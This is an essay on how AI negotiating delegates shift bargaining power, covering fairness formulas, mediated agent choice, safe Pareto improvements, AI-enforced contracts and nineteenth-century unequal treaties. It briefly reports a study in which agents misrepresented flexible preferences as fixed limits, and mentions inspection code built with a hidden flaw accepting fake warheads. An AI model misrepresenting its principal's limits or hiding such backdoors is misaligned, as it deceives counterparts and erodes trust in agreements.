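A principal could tell a delegate to refuse anything below 34. Chlass and Miettinen, who study binding commitments in a laboratory ultimatum game, note that in theory such commitments typically change only how the gains are divided, as long as backing down is a choice and both sides know its cost.

An instruction to a delegate would in some ways be a stronger commitment than anger, because software keeps following it when a person might calm down overnight or be charmed into giving in. An instruction can also set any minimum. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, the least a responder will accept out of 100 is 100α ÷ (1 + 2α), where α measures how much they dislike being behind. That minimum stays below 50 however large α becomes, so anger at being behind can support a demand for nearly half, but not for 70.

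That can help or hurt the weaker side, because the stronger side can give instructions too. Suppose a landlord and a tenant are dividing 100, and the landlord's delegate will accept no less than 70 while the tenant's will accept no less than 34. The minimums add up to 104, so there is no deal. If the landlord gets 40 without a deal and the tenant gets nothing, the tenant will probably change their instruction first.

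The tenant can also withdraw an instruction more easily than they can stop being angry. A tenant who would refuse 20 in anger may read about the same offer calmly in a summary, decide that 20 is better than nothing, and tell the delegate to accept. The instruction would be firm only if the tenant couldn't change it during the talks, and few people would want to negotiate over their housing that way.

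The other side must also believe the instruction exists. Pan and colleagues found that agents with active users presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit in 17 per cent of runs, compared with 3 per cent without a user. If agents often bluff about limits, other agents will learn to ignore real limits.

A delegate could prove the lowest offer it will accept, perhaps by letting a trusted third party inspect its instructions, but proposers could then offer less to responders who will accept less. Suppose a proposer is splitting 100, and half of all responders will accept 20 while the other half insist on 40. If the proposer can't tell them apart, offering 20 earns 80 half the time, or 40 on average, while offering 40 earns 60 every time, so everyone is offered 40. If every delegate proves its limit, half of the responders get only 20. People's tempers protect them partly because proposers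 don't know exactly what each person will accept, much as a single price protects buyers when a seller doesn't know what each would pay.

A go-between can also treat a limit as a target. In *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game*, proposers set limits on what a go-between could offer, and the go-betweens treated these limits much like suggestions. If AI delegates did the same, one told to accept no less than 34 might settle for 34 when it could have got 45.

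Finally, a delegate has to recognise an unfair offer. In the ultimatum game, both players know there are 100 units to divide. A tenant's delegate usually doesn't know how low a rent the landlord would accept, so it can enforce a maximum rent more easily than a fair share of the gains. Designers could try to build a sense of fairness into the delegate instead, but it would still lack this information.

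An instruction to refuse unfair offers is most useful to someone who bargains often and can do without some deals. A supplier with a hundred customers can turn down the worst offers and become known for it. A tenant who has to move this week and has only one flat to choose from would probably be worse off losing the flat than paying the unfair rent, and a loyal delegate should point that out before accepting the instruction.

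## Whether delegates can be built to bargain from fairness norms instead of threats

Delegates on both sides could be built to look for a fair division, regardless of how much harm either principal could do or how long either could wait. This is more ambitious than telling one delegate to refuse bad offers, which doesn't change what the other side's delegate asks for. The designers would have to choose a formula for dividing the gains and a baseline for measuring them. Economists have proposed many formulas, but the choice of baseline usually matters more.

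### Two other formulas

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky (1975) proposed that each side should get the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. Let m₁ and m₂ be the highest payoffs each side could get without pushing the other below its disagreement point. Their solution is the best agreement for which

(u₁ − d₁) ÷ (m₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂) ÷ (m₂ − d₂)

The egalitarian solution makes the smaller of the two gains as large as possible, which usually means equal gains.

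One attraction of equal gains is that new options never hurt either side. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) calls this property resource monotonicity. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution has a weaker form of it, in which new options hurt nobody as long as they don't change the most that either side could hope for, but Nash's solution lacks even this. Suppose two sides can choose payoffs of (75, 75), (100, 0) or (0, 100), or draw lots among them, and get nothing if they disagree. Nash's solution is (75, 75). If an agreement worth (100, 70) then becomes available, Nash's solution moves there, and the second side loses 5 even though its options have only improved. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution would instead give each side about 77.

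With 100 units to divide and disagreement payoffs of (40, 0), however, all three solutions give a 70/30 split. The first side could get at most 100 and the second at most 60, so each could gain at most 60. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution gives each side half of that gain, or 30, as do the Nash and equal-gains solutions. The three always coincide when both sides value money in proportion to its amount, because the most either can gain is the whole surplus. Changing the disagreement payoffs to (0, 0) makes all three splits 50/50.

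The formulas differ when one side values money in a more complicated way. In an earlier example, the disagreement payoffs were (0, 0) and the second side's utility was the square root of its money:

| Solution | First side's money | Second side's money |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 67 | 33 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 62 | 38 |
| Egalitarian | 10 | 90 |
| Egalitarian, with the second side's utility multiplied by 10 | 62 | 38 |

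The last two rows describe the same person on two different scales. The egalitarian solution requires someone to decide how one person's utility compares with another's, and that choice can greatly change the split. It also rewards a delegate for making its principal seem hard to please, since a person who gets little utility from money needs more of it to gain equally. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution avoids this problem, but here it moves only about 5 units to the needier side.

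### Taking threats out of the baseline

Gauthier set out a corrected baseline in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), hoping to show that rational, self-interested people would accept moral limits. The formula is close to Kalai and Smorodinsky's, but the parties start from what each would have if nobody had gained by making anyone else worse off. To test whether one person has made another worse off, Gauthier asks how the second would have fared if the first had been absent.

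In the earlier threat example, one side could do 40 worth of damage to the other while losing 10 itself, and Nash's theory gave it 65 of the 100. Gauthier's baseline excludes the threat, so the disagreement payoffs return to (0, 0) and the split is 50/50.

Gauthier argues that the stronger side has a reason to bargain without threats, because it can expect others to comply willingly only with agreements that don't build in the results of coercion. He imagines masters who spend a great deal on coercing their slaves. Both groups might gain from a deal in which the slaves served willingly and the masters gave up coercion. But once the coercion stopped, the former slaves would have no reason to keep serving on those terms.

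This argument is good when the weaker side can break the agreement later, but much less convincing if the stronger side can keep its means of coercion or enforce the contract automatically. A master may also gain more from coercion, even after paying for it, than from any deal on the corrected baseline. Gauthier's critics therefore doubt that self-interest alone can justify the correction, which may already assume the morality it was meant to explain.

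The correction also leaves most inequality in place. If the first side's 40 comes from its own work or an honest inheritance, the split stays at 70/30. The drowning swimmer would be no better off if the boat owner had never existed, so demanding $100,000 for a rescue passes Gauthier's test. A firm whose AI can run the plant during a strike probably passes too, since the workers would not gain another job if the firm didn't exist.

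A delegate would also need to know how each side got what it has. Two loyal delegates would probably give different accounts of this, and a shared formula would not help them decide which was true.

### The power to walk away

Designers could go further than Gauthier and have delegates ignore any differences in what the parties could do without a deal. The delegates would then always bargain from (0, 0) and propose a 50/50 split.

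A side that can get 40 alone would accept a 50/50 split, and the other side would get 50 instead of the 30 it gets under Nash's solution. But a side that can get 60 alone would reject 50/50, leaving the other with nothing and wasting the 40 they could have gained together. The fairest deal it would accept is 60/40, or just over 60 for itself if it must gain something by agreeing. Nash's solution would be 80/20.

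A workable rule would be to split the total equally unless one side could get more than half alone, in which case that side would receive only what it could get alone.

| What the stronger side can get alone | Weaker side's share under Nash | Weaker side's share in the fairest acceptable deal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 30 | 50 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 90 | 5 | 10 |

The weaker side gains the most from this rule, 25, when the stronger side can get exactly 50 alone. Above 50, the gain shrinks as the inequality grows. Workers whose employer can produce 90 without them would get 10 instead of 5, which is still very little. No fairness norm could get them more in a voluntary deal, because the employer would do better alone.

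Rubinstein's model predicts these same terms when a party can get its alternative only by leaving the talks for good. The norm would therefore change the outcome mainly where the stronger side can benefit from its alternative during the talks, like a firm that keeps producing during a strike. Delegates following the norm would treat that firm's income as if the firm could earn it only by ending talks with its workers for good.

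The stronger side would still have a reason to exaggerate. If its real alternative is worth 40, claiming 45 would gain it nothing under this rule, but a believable claim of 60 would raise its share from 50 to 60.

### Why principals would choose a different delegate

The harder problem is getting people to use fair-minded delegates. If a principal could get 40 without a deal, a delegate that pressed this advantage would get it 70, provided the other side's delegate gave way, while a delegate that followed the fairness norm would get it 50. Unless the principal cares about the other side, it is 20 worse off with the fair-minded delegate. A company that sold only fair-minded delegates would be selling the stronger party a worse product, and a delegate that gave up the 20 against its principal's wishes would not be loyal. The weaker party would want the stronger party to use a fair-minded delegate,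 but it doesn't get to choose.

Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, treat this choice as a game that people play before their agents meet. They argue that a mediator, such as the platform that hosts the negotiation, should influence which agents people deploy. In one example, each of two parties chooses between an expensive model and a cheap one. The second party can also add a tool that looks up market prices, which improves the deal and shifts bargaining power towards that party. The payoffs, after paying for the technology, include these:

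| What the parties deploy | First party | Second party | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive models, no tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
| Cheap models, with the tool | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Cheap models, no tool | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

Left to themselves, the parties end up in the second row, although both would do better in the first. If the platform bans the tool, they end up in the third row, where the total is higher.

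Madmon and Tennenholtz count this as an improvement because they mostly measure success by the total. But the first party takes all the gain and the second does slightly worse, so an equal result becomes unequal. A tool that looks up market prices is also what a tenant or a first-time seller might need. Madmon and Tennenholtz mention that a mediator could aim for fairness instead, for example by minimizing the squared difference between the two payoffs. By that measure, the original result of 3.90 each was already perfect, and so would be a result in which both got nothing. A mediator would need to account for both the total and how it is divided.

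The second test uses results from bargaining between real models. Each side could choose from 13, all of them now old. When each side picked the model that served it best, the total payoff was about 0.073. Restricting both sides to one company's models, excluding an outdated one, raised the total by about 11 per cent. Recommending a pair of models and giving those who followed the recommendation vouchers worth about a tenth of the original total raised it by about 30 per cent.

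Vouchers could in principle be used to pay the stronger side to use a fair-minded delegate. In the example of dividing 100, the stronger side would want at least 20 to give up its advantage. If the weaker side paid, the split would return to 70/30, so someone else would have to pay. A rule that applied to everyone on a platform would be cheaper, provided that the stronger side couldn't easily trade elsewhere. Madmon and Tennenholtz also discuss requiring that a mediator make nobody worse off. Such a rule would reassure powerful parties, but if "worse off" meant worse than the deals they get now, it would protect their 70.

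### Fair by whose rule?

Even people who sincerely want a fair deal can disagree about what it is. Sometimes a coin toss can settle the disagreement. If one communication format gives two parties payoffs of 5 and 3, and another gives them 3 and 5, tossing a coin gives each party 4 on average. Stastny and colleagues point out that every impartial standard of fairness accepts this solution when the two parties are in symmetric positions.

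Delegates that follow different fairness norms can fail to reach an agreement. In one of the paper's examples, two players must choose the same option or get nothing. One option gives them 4 and 1, and the other gives them 2 each. A delegate that wants the largest total should choose the first option, which gives 5 in all. A delegate that wants the most for the worse-off player should choose the second. A coin toss between the two options gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average, which is best by Nash's measure. If one delegate follows the first rule and the other follows the second, they choose different options and both players get nothing.

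Stastny and colleagues trained AI agents to test how much cooperation suffers from normative disagreement, in which agents follow different ideas of fairness. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, separately trained agents usually cooperated when they met. In lopsided bargaining games, they did somewhat worse if they followed the same idea of fairness and much worse if they followed different ones. In one game, an agent punished its partner for trying to follow a different impartial rule, which it treated as cheating.

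A partial remedy is to give each agent several acceptable rules and let it switch when it notices that the other is following a different one. In the simpler of the two bargaining games, this prevented failures unless the agents had no rule in common. But a flexible agent will end up following whichever of its rules an inflexible opponent insists on. A principal therefore has a reason to send a delegate that accepts only the rule that favours that principal. In the example above, the player who stands to get 4 would benefit from insisting on maximising the total.

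This brings leverage back in another form, because a large company that negotiates with thousands of people can build its preferred principle into all its delegates and leave the other parties to adapt. Public agreement on one rule for each kind of bargain would prevent this, though the parties would then have to bargain or vote over the rule.

A shared fairness rule isn't enough to guarantee a trade either. In Xie's model of pricing agents, two delegates that must both leave the buyer half the value can fail to trade because the seller's delegate estimates a higher value than the buyer's. To prevent this, the seller must promise the buyer a larger share than the buyer insists on, by enough to cover the gap between the estimates. Suppose the seller's delegate thinks the good is worth 100 and the buyer's thinks it is worth 80. If the seller promises to leave the buyer 60 per cent of the value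 and the buyer insists on only 50, the seller asks for 40 and the buyer will pay up to 40. They trade, but they wouldn't if the estimates were any further apart.

The seller's delegate could also share its evidence about what the good is worth, but Xie points out that the same evidence can help it justify a higher price. A valuation from an independent source that both sides trust might help a buyer more than a cleverer fairness rule.

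### Making threats harmless

If the stronger side won't give up its threats, the parties may still be able to agree to avoid the damage from carrying them out. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed this idea, which they call safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to a strategic situation, or to the delegates' instructions, that leave every party at least as well off as it would have been without the change, whatever the delegates would have done.

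An improvement is "safe" if nobody has to predict how the original situation would have turned out. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) illustrates why such predictions are difficult to avoid, using Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Someone who can either let Alice and Bob play Chicken or give them $5 each can't tell which they would prefer without knowing who would swerve. A safe improvement doesn't require this knowledge because it makes the outcomes better without changing how the players behave.

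One side can do 40 worth of damage at a cost of 10 and therefore gets 65 of the 100. If the talks break down one time in ten and the threat is carried out, that side gets 57.5 on average and the other gets 27.5. Now suppose both principals agree in advance that their delegates will bargain exactly as before, but that a breakdown will lead only to simulated damage. The split is still 65/35 when the talks succeed, but both sides get 0 instead of −10 and −40 when they fail.

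| How the delegates bargain | First side's average | Second side's average |
|---|---|---|
| With real threats | 57.5 | 27.5 |
| With simulated threats | 58.5 | 31.5 |
| From (0, 0), with no threats | 45 | 45 |

Both sides gain from simulating the threat, no matter how often talks break down. The second side gains more because it had more to lose, but the first still ends up with nearly twice as much. The first side would refuse the fair baseline in the last row, which is why simulating threats is easier to agree on but does so little for fairness.

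The approach depends on the delegates treating the simulated damage as real. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states the underlying assumption that players will reach corresponding outcomes in two games if the games have the same structure and neither contains an option that is always worse than another. The second side would be tempted to break this assumption by telling its delegate to ignore simulated threats, since they do no harm. The first side would then go back to real threats. The principals therefore need to make commitments that the other side can check, which may be easier with software than with people.

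*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes another method, called renegotiation. Each delegate is a program that works out what it would have done by default. If the two defaults would lead to a wasteful result, such as a fight, both programs switch to an outcome that leaves neither side worse off than the defaults would. Because the defaults set that baseline, a side with a more threatening default keeps much of its advantage.

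Making threats harmless could also encourage people to make more of them. A party that used to keep quiet because it would lose 10 in a breakdown might start making demands once it would lose nothing. The guarantee compares outcomes of an existing dispute, so it doesn't cover disputes that would not otherwise have begun.

### What developers tell delegates about the other side

Some developers are already working on rules for delegates. In October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had been asking law firms how AI agents should negotiate. According to a Swedish account of the report, *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), the company wanted to understand how lawyers push for their clients while respecting the need for a reasonable outcome. It had also considered having users sign a document setting out the agent's task and rules, and was weighing how often an agent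 should check with its user and how suspicious it should be of other agents. The details came from unnamed people close to the company, and Anthropic declined to comment.

Lawyers are an interesting model for AI delegates because they owe much more to their client than to the other side. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer may not lie to the other side about important facts, and doesn't have to press for every possible advantage. But the client decides whether to accept a settlement. A landlord's lawyer can tell the landlord that a demand is unfair, but has no general duty to make sure the tenant gets a fair share.

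Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models similarly asks Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation, but not to represent that party's interests. Rules like this can protect a tenant from lies and bullying, but they do not stop a polite, truthful delegate from asking for 70 because its principal could get 40 alone. Colliander also reports that Anthropic's researchers compared agents with American stockbrokers, who must look for the best available price, and suggested testing whether an agent has understood its client. Those duties protect the client and would do nothing for the other party.

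A company that did want fair-minded delegates would have to train them carefully. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) reviews experiments in which language models picked up some fairness from their general training, with no guarantee that it would last. In one, further training to maximise a model's own reward destroyed the balance between the two sides in a bargaining game. In another, different training restored nearly equal results. The paper concludes that designers should enforce fairness with a separate check on each deal. Such a check could catch a bad division of known gains, but someone would still have to choose the baseline.

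Anthropic's book exchange, Project Swap, provides the best evidence that delegates can be considerate without leaving their principals much worse off. Half the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were told to also help everyone get a book they liked. Colliander reports that the ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while upgrading from Haiku to Opus had about six times that effect. 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese account of the same news, adds that some cooperative agents deliberately took books their principals had ranked lower so that everyone would get one.

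Ruthless agents had little to gain in the exchange because nobody could threaten anyone or live comfortably off an alternative while the others waited. Where ruthlessness gains so little, many people might be happy to use a considerate delegate, especially among colleagues. But a landlord who could get 40 without the tenant would give up 20 out of every 100 by using one.

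## Whether AI enforcement would make unfair agreements permanent

A landlord whose delegate wins 70 out of every 100 may not keep that share for long. The tenant can move out, stop paying or ask for better terms, and a court may refuse to enforce the harshest clauses. Automated monitoring alone would make it hard for tenants to underpay quietly, as the Malaysian rice farmers did. If AI could also carry out a contract's terms by itself, for example by taking a payment or locking a door, tenants could lose some of their other options.

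### How unfair agreements usually end

People can usually break a contract if they are willing to pay for it. English and American courts normally order damages, a sum that leaves the other side as well off as if the contract had gone ahead. They less often order people to do what they promised, and they won't make an employee keep working.

Courts can also release a party altogether. In 1965 an American appeals court heard a case about a furniture shop whose contracts let it repossess everything a customer had bought on credit over several years if she fell behind on payments. The court ruled that judges may refuse to enforce an unconscionable contract, one whose terms unreasonably favour one side when the other had no meaningful choice. Duress and some serious mistakes can also undo a contract. But Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out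 that these doctrines cover only fairly extreme cases, and that poor judgement alone isn't enough. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do almost all human work.) Courts would almost certainly uphold a 70/30 split between two informed adults.

Sometimes events end an agreement. In 1902 a man hired rooms in London to watch Edward VII's coronation procession. The procession was postponed because the king fell ill, and a court later excused the man from paying the rest of the rent. Bankruptcy cancels many debts that people can't pay. Other agreements go unenforced because a creditor misses the deadline for suing or a landlord forgets to collect a charge. A party whose alternatives have improved can also threaten to leave unless the other side agrees to new terms.

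| Way out | What automated monitoring and execution would change |
|---|---|
| Breaking the contract and paying damages | Software could take the payment or cut off the service first |
| Asking a court to void the terms | Still possible, but the weaker side might have to sue to get its money back |
| Changed circumstances | Software would carry on unless the contract covered the event or a court stepped in |
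| Bankruptcy | Still possible, but the software might already have emptied the account |
| Neglect | Would almost disappear |
| Renegotiation | Still possible, but the weaker side could no longer threaten to stop performing |

Some American lenders already fit devices that stop a borrower's car from starting when a payment is late. The device doesn't change the law on unfair loans, but a borrower whose car has been disabled has to challenge the loan in court without the use of the car.

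Who has to sue matters a great deal in small disputes. If a tenant withholds rent over a broken boiler, the landlord must decide whether a lawsuit is worth the trouble, but if software collects the rent automatically, that decision falls to the tenant. A cheap delegate could prepare the tenant's claim, but the landlord would have the money in the meantime.

### A 70/30 split ten years later

Suppose the two sides in the earlier example, with alternatives of 40 and nothing, sign a contract to split 100 a year 70/30. Ten years later, the second side's alternative has also risen to 40. If they bargained again, the surplus would be 20 and each side would get 50. A contract that neither can break keeps the split at 70/30, so the second side gets 20 a year less than it would by bargaining again, because its alternative was worse when it signed.

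Ordinary damages could have the same effect. If the second side left, the first would get 40 instead of 70, so full damages would be 30. The second side would keep only 10 of its 40 and would do better to stay. It can credibly threaten to leave only if it expects to pay less than 10 in damages, perhaps because the first side would struggle to prove its loss or collect the money.

| What the second side expects to pay for leaving | What it would have left | Split after new talks |
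|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 50/50 |
| 5 | 35 | 55/45 |
| 30 (full damages) | 10 | 70/30 |

The law as written would therefore protect the old split nearly as well as perfect software would. The weaker side gets better terms mainly because courts are slow and expensive and often fail to collect everything a party owes. AI could remove the weaker side's protection without any change in the law.

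Damages and perfect enforcement give different results if the second side's alternative rises to 70. The two sides could then get a total of 110 apart but only 100 together. Under a damages rule, the second side leaves, pays the first 30 and keeps 40, so the first still has its 70. Under perfect enforcement, the second side needs the first's permission to leave and has to pay for it. If they split the extra 10 equally, the first side gets 75 and the second gets 35.

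Private contracts like these would last only as long as governments allowed. A legislature could limit the length of contracts or require enforcement software to obey court orders. No such authority exists above states, so an unfair treaty might be harder to escape than an unfair private contract.

### How an agreement could last for centuries

Constitutions and treaties often weaken because their founders die, later leaders want something else, or new technology changes the balance of power. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) explains how AGI could remove some of these causes. A dominant country could train an AGI whose goal is to enforce a constitution, and make all police and military machines obey that constitution. It could also store copies of the AGI in several places and reload the original to check that later versions still had the same goal.

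Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify that all of the other's military and police AIs obeyed it. Forethought thinks some such treaties would probably benefit both sides by sparing them the harms of war, and they need not last forever.

An arrangement could become permanent in stages. A government that was secure for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Seven such stages would last 1,270 years. If each stage had a 95 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing all seven would be about 70 per cent, but at 80 per cent per stage it would be only 21 per cent. The argument therefore works only if a government becomes very secure early on and stays that way. Forethought isn't confident that this will happen, though it thinks events in our lifetimes are reasonably likely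 to have extremely long-lasting effects.

Rival states might even choose such an arrangement. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes two countries that agree the first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. Both could save lives and money by dividing the disputed resources 60/40. But the first country might use its new resources to demand more, so the second may not trust the deal. If both trusted an AI to enforce it, they could give up their weapons in return for the shares they could expect to win with their present strength. Small agreements might then lead to larger ones, until a single enforcer held all serious military power.

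Such a settlement could be peaceful and very unfair. Its terms would depend on who was strongest when it was signed, and a country that was weak then could never become strong enough to demand a revision. If the AIs were loyal to political leaders rather than to their populations, the leaders could also agree to take what they wanted from everyone else.

Critics of this prediction think war could come first. As the stakes rise, a state that fears losing everything may attack before anyone has built an enforcer it trusts. The prediction holds only if AI makes agreement easier more quickly than it helps one side seize control, and there is little evidence on which will happen first. A reader commenting on Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* adds that powerful parties have often broken deals once they had the upper hand.

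A trusted enforcer should prevent that, but rivals would have to build it together. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest that shows why this is difficult. Contestants had to write nuclear inspection code that would look legitimate to experts and pass its tests, but later accept fake warheads as real. If a country could hide something similar in a shared enforcer, only its rival would be bound by the agreement.

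### Who enforces the agreement against the enforcer?

The same problem arises within a country. *The Political Coase Theorem* (Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas, 2014) describes a political version of the Coase theorem that predicts efficient policies no matter how bargaining power is distributed. The economist Daron Acemoglu objects that people with political power can't credibly promise not to abuse it, a point Krier conceded earlier.

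In the earlier bargain over new rules, the weak party would pay the strong one 30 a year for agreeing to the change. But the weak party could stop paying once the strong party gave up its power, and if the strong party kept enough power to collect the 30, it could also collect 40 or 50. The two parties may therefore keep the old rules even though both would gain from changing them.

AI enforcement could hold both parties to their promises if neither controlled it. If the strong party controlled it, only the weak party would have to keep its promises. Even a neutral system could favour one side if it mainly enforced terms that were easy to measure. Software can check at once whether a tenant has paid the rent, but it may be harder to judge whether the landlord has fixed the damp within a reasonable time.

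Equal penalties can also bind one side more than the other. Assadi discusses a proposal that countries signing environmental treaties should put money in escrow with a third party and lose it if they break their promises. If two countries each deposit 20, but cheating would gain the stronger one 30 and the weaker one 10, the deposit gives only the weaker one a reason to comply. Each country's deposit would have to match what it could gain by cheating.

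Krier replies that AI could make abuses of power riskier. If agents publicly recorded who owned what and at what price, a government would find it harder to steal unnoticed. Automated audits could follow public spending and look for signs of corruption or regulatory capture.

Such audits deter a ruler only if someone can punish the broken promises they reveal. Suppose a ruler would gain 30 by breaking a promise. If people notice only one time in five, the penalty has to exceed 150 to deter a ruler who cares about the average result. With perfect auditing, any penalty above 30 is enough. But if the ruler controls the courts and can ignore voters, there is no penalty, and even perfect auditing won't deter the ruler. Krier's reply therefore works well for a democracy whose independent courts lack information, but it is much weaker for a dictatorship.

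In a laboratory experiment, Galiani and colleagues found that people reached better joint outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even when one player had more of these than the other and even when using them meant shifting political power. But only large improvements in the ability to commit had a significant effect, which suggests that smaller ones may not help much. These results measure the players' total gain, so they don't show that commitment made the division fairer.

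### When the weaker side needs strict enforcement

Bargaining power can also shift further towards the stronger side. In the 70/30 example, suppose the first side's alternative rises from 40 to 60 while the second side still has nothing. Renegotiating would produce an 80/20 split, so an unbreakable contract protects the second side's 30.

In the earlier example of a firm and its workers, the workers' share fell from 50 to 5 as AI took over their work. A strictly enforced agreement signed at the start would have kept it at 50, as long as the firm couldn't escape by closing the plant and opening another. If the critics are right that AI will keep weakening workers' position, workers should want to sign long contracts early. A long contract signed after they had lost their leverage would lock in a small share.

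Strict enforcement also helps people who can't enforce promises themselves. A cleaner whose client refuses to pay 80 will seldom sue, while a large supplier can hire a lawyer or stop deliveries. Krier suggests automated escrow for agreements that cost more to enforce than they are worth. The client would deposit the 80 beforehand, and the cleaner would get it as soon as the work was finished.

Some useful deals can't happen without a reliable promise. Suppose a small supplier must spend 60 on equipment that is useful only to one large buyer, after which the two can earn 100 together. Once the supplier has spent the money, the buyer can reopen the talks and demand an even split of the 100. The supplier would get 50 and lose 10, so it won't buy the equipment. If the buyer can bind itself to pay 80, both sides end up 20 ahead. Making contracts easier to break would protect some weak parties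 from bad deals but deprive others of good ones.

### Expiry dates, reviews and caps

Agreements could be enforceable but temporary. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) lists explicitly temporary commitments among the ways to keep society's options open. Forethought suggests that an early deal between great powers could cover only the resources they expect to use within about 20 years. Its example is the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. Arguably, they would not have signed without the option of a review.

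But an expiry date helps the weaker side only if its position improves. If one side has pulled ahead by then, the new terms will favor it. Forethought also warns that both sides may race to strengthen their positions before the deadline, which could destroy the original deal.

A review clause that only the weaker side can use would avoid part of this problem. Suppose two changes are equally likely, and only one will happen. Either the second side's alternative will rise to 40 and new talks would end at 50/50, or the first side's will rise to 60 and new talks would end at 80/20.

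| Contract | Second side's share if its own position improves | If the first side's improves | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent 70/30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Expires after ten years | 50 | 20 | 35 |
| Second side may ask for new terms | 50 | 30 | 40 |

The one-sided review is best for the second side, but it leaves the first side 10 worse off on average than a permanent deal. The first side would probably ask for more than 70 at the start in return, unless the law required such clauses in every contract of that kind. Krier similarly imagines parties putting a price on stability and flexibility, so that basic property rights stay fixed while rules about noise or parking stay negotiable. But a tenant who needs a flat today may be unable to pay much for flexibility.

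Parties could also agree to let a future AI model void their deal if it finds that one of them badly misjudged the terms. Forethought notes that the model would have to distinguish a real mistake from regret about how things turned out. Such a clause would help people who signed something they didn't understand, but it wouldn't release the second side from the 70/30 split, since that side understood the terms and accepted them for lack of a better option.

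A cap on what people can stake doesn't depend on anyone judging the deal. Forethought suggests that nobody should be able to commit more than, say, 10 per cent of their eventual claim on future resources. It cites Russia in the 1990s as an example of what can go wrong. The government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of national wealth, but most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. A 10 per cent cap would have left the sellers with most of their claim, though it would also have limited the cash they could raise during hyperinflation.

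For everyday contracts, the law could require software to delay enforcement during a dispute. If a tenant disputed a charge, the software could hold the money in escrow until a court or arbitrator had looked at the case. However, delay favours whoever can afford to wait. An employer could dispute a worker's wages and leave the worker unable to pay the rent, so it would be better for the software to pay wages first and let the employer sue to recover them.

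## What unequal treaties and coerced settlements show

In the nineteenth century, strong states often negotiated with weak ones while warships waited nearby. The treaties the weak states signed were unfair, but they usually left both sides better off than a breakdown in talks would have. No court could revise the terms, and some lasted a century. China, Japan and Haiti all accepted such terms and later got them changed, for different reasons.

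### China, 1842–1943

By August 1842 British forces had fought their way to Nanjing and cut the Grand Canal, which carried grain to Beijing. Chinese negotiators signed a peace on board a British warship. The *Treaty of Nanking*, in the text published by "The World and Japan" Database, opened five ports to British merchants, gave Britain the island of Hong Kong and charged China $21 million, including $12 million for the cost of the British expedition. In return, British forces would leave Nanjing and "no longer molest or stop the Trade of China" once the emperor had agreed and the first instalment had arrived. They would keep two other islands until China had paid in full and opened the ports. These terms openly show China's disagreement point, the outcome it faced without a deal, which was continued occupation and obstruction of its trade.

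The *Supplementary Treaty Signed at the Bogue*, which followed in 1843, fixed China's tariff, so China could no longer raise its import duties without British consent. Trade regulations attached to the treaty let British consuls try British subjects accused of crimes in China, an arrangement called extraterritoriality. Kayaoglu's *Legal Imperialism* gives an example of extraterritoriality from Japan. In 1886 a British freighter sank off the Japanese coast. The officers and crew took the lifeboats, every Japanese passenger drowned, and a British court in Japan acquitted the crew. By about 1926 Britain had 26 courts in China, and the United States and France had 18 each.

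The supplement also contained a most-favoured-nation clause, which gave British subjects any new privilege the emperor later granted to another country's subjects. The Americans obtained similar protection in 1844. Under their treaty, as published by GovInfo, American merchants would never pay higher duties than those of any other nation. The treaty also allowed for revision after twelve years. Britain's did not, but in 1854 Britain used its most-favoured-nation clause to claim the same right. China refused, and two years later the countries were at war again, partly over British demands for wider access.

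China recovered control of its tariff between 1928 and 1930, but the British and American courts remained until 1943. On 11 January that year, Britain signed the *Treaty for the Relinquishment of Extra-Territorial Rights in China* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1943) and the United States signed a matching treaty. The China Project's *A long war won* emphasises that China was by then their ally against Japan. Japanese troops held most of the ports where the courts had sat, so the privileges were almost worthless, and keeping them offended an ally. Roosevelt told the Senate in *Transmittal to Congress of a Treaty for the Relinquishment of Extraterritorial Rights* that the treaty's spirit would please all the allied peoples. Britain was less generous about Hong Kong, which it wanted back after the war and kept until 1997.

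### Japan, 1858–1911

Japan had not been defeated by anyone when it signed its commercial treaty with the United States in July 1858. The American consul, Townsend Harris, had little naval force of his own. *The Revision of Japan's Early Commercial Treaties* (Cortazzi, Hoare and colleagues, 1999) says that he used reports of the British fighting in China to press for concessions, although British ministers had told their own representatives not to threaten Japan. A threat from a third party can worsen one side's disagreement point as effectively as a threat from the other side, even if the third party has no plan to carry it out.

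The treaty opened more ports, fixed import duties at between 5 and 35 per cent, and gave American consuls jurisdiction over Americans, but Japan got a ban on opium imports and kept foreign merchants out of the interior. Britain, France and others soon obtained similar treaties. In 1866, three years after a British fleet destroyed half the town of Kagoshima, the foreign envoys got the import duties cut to a uniform 5 per cent.

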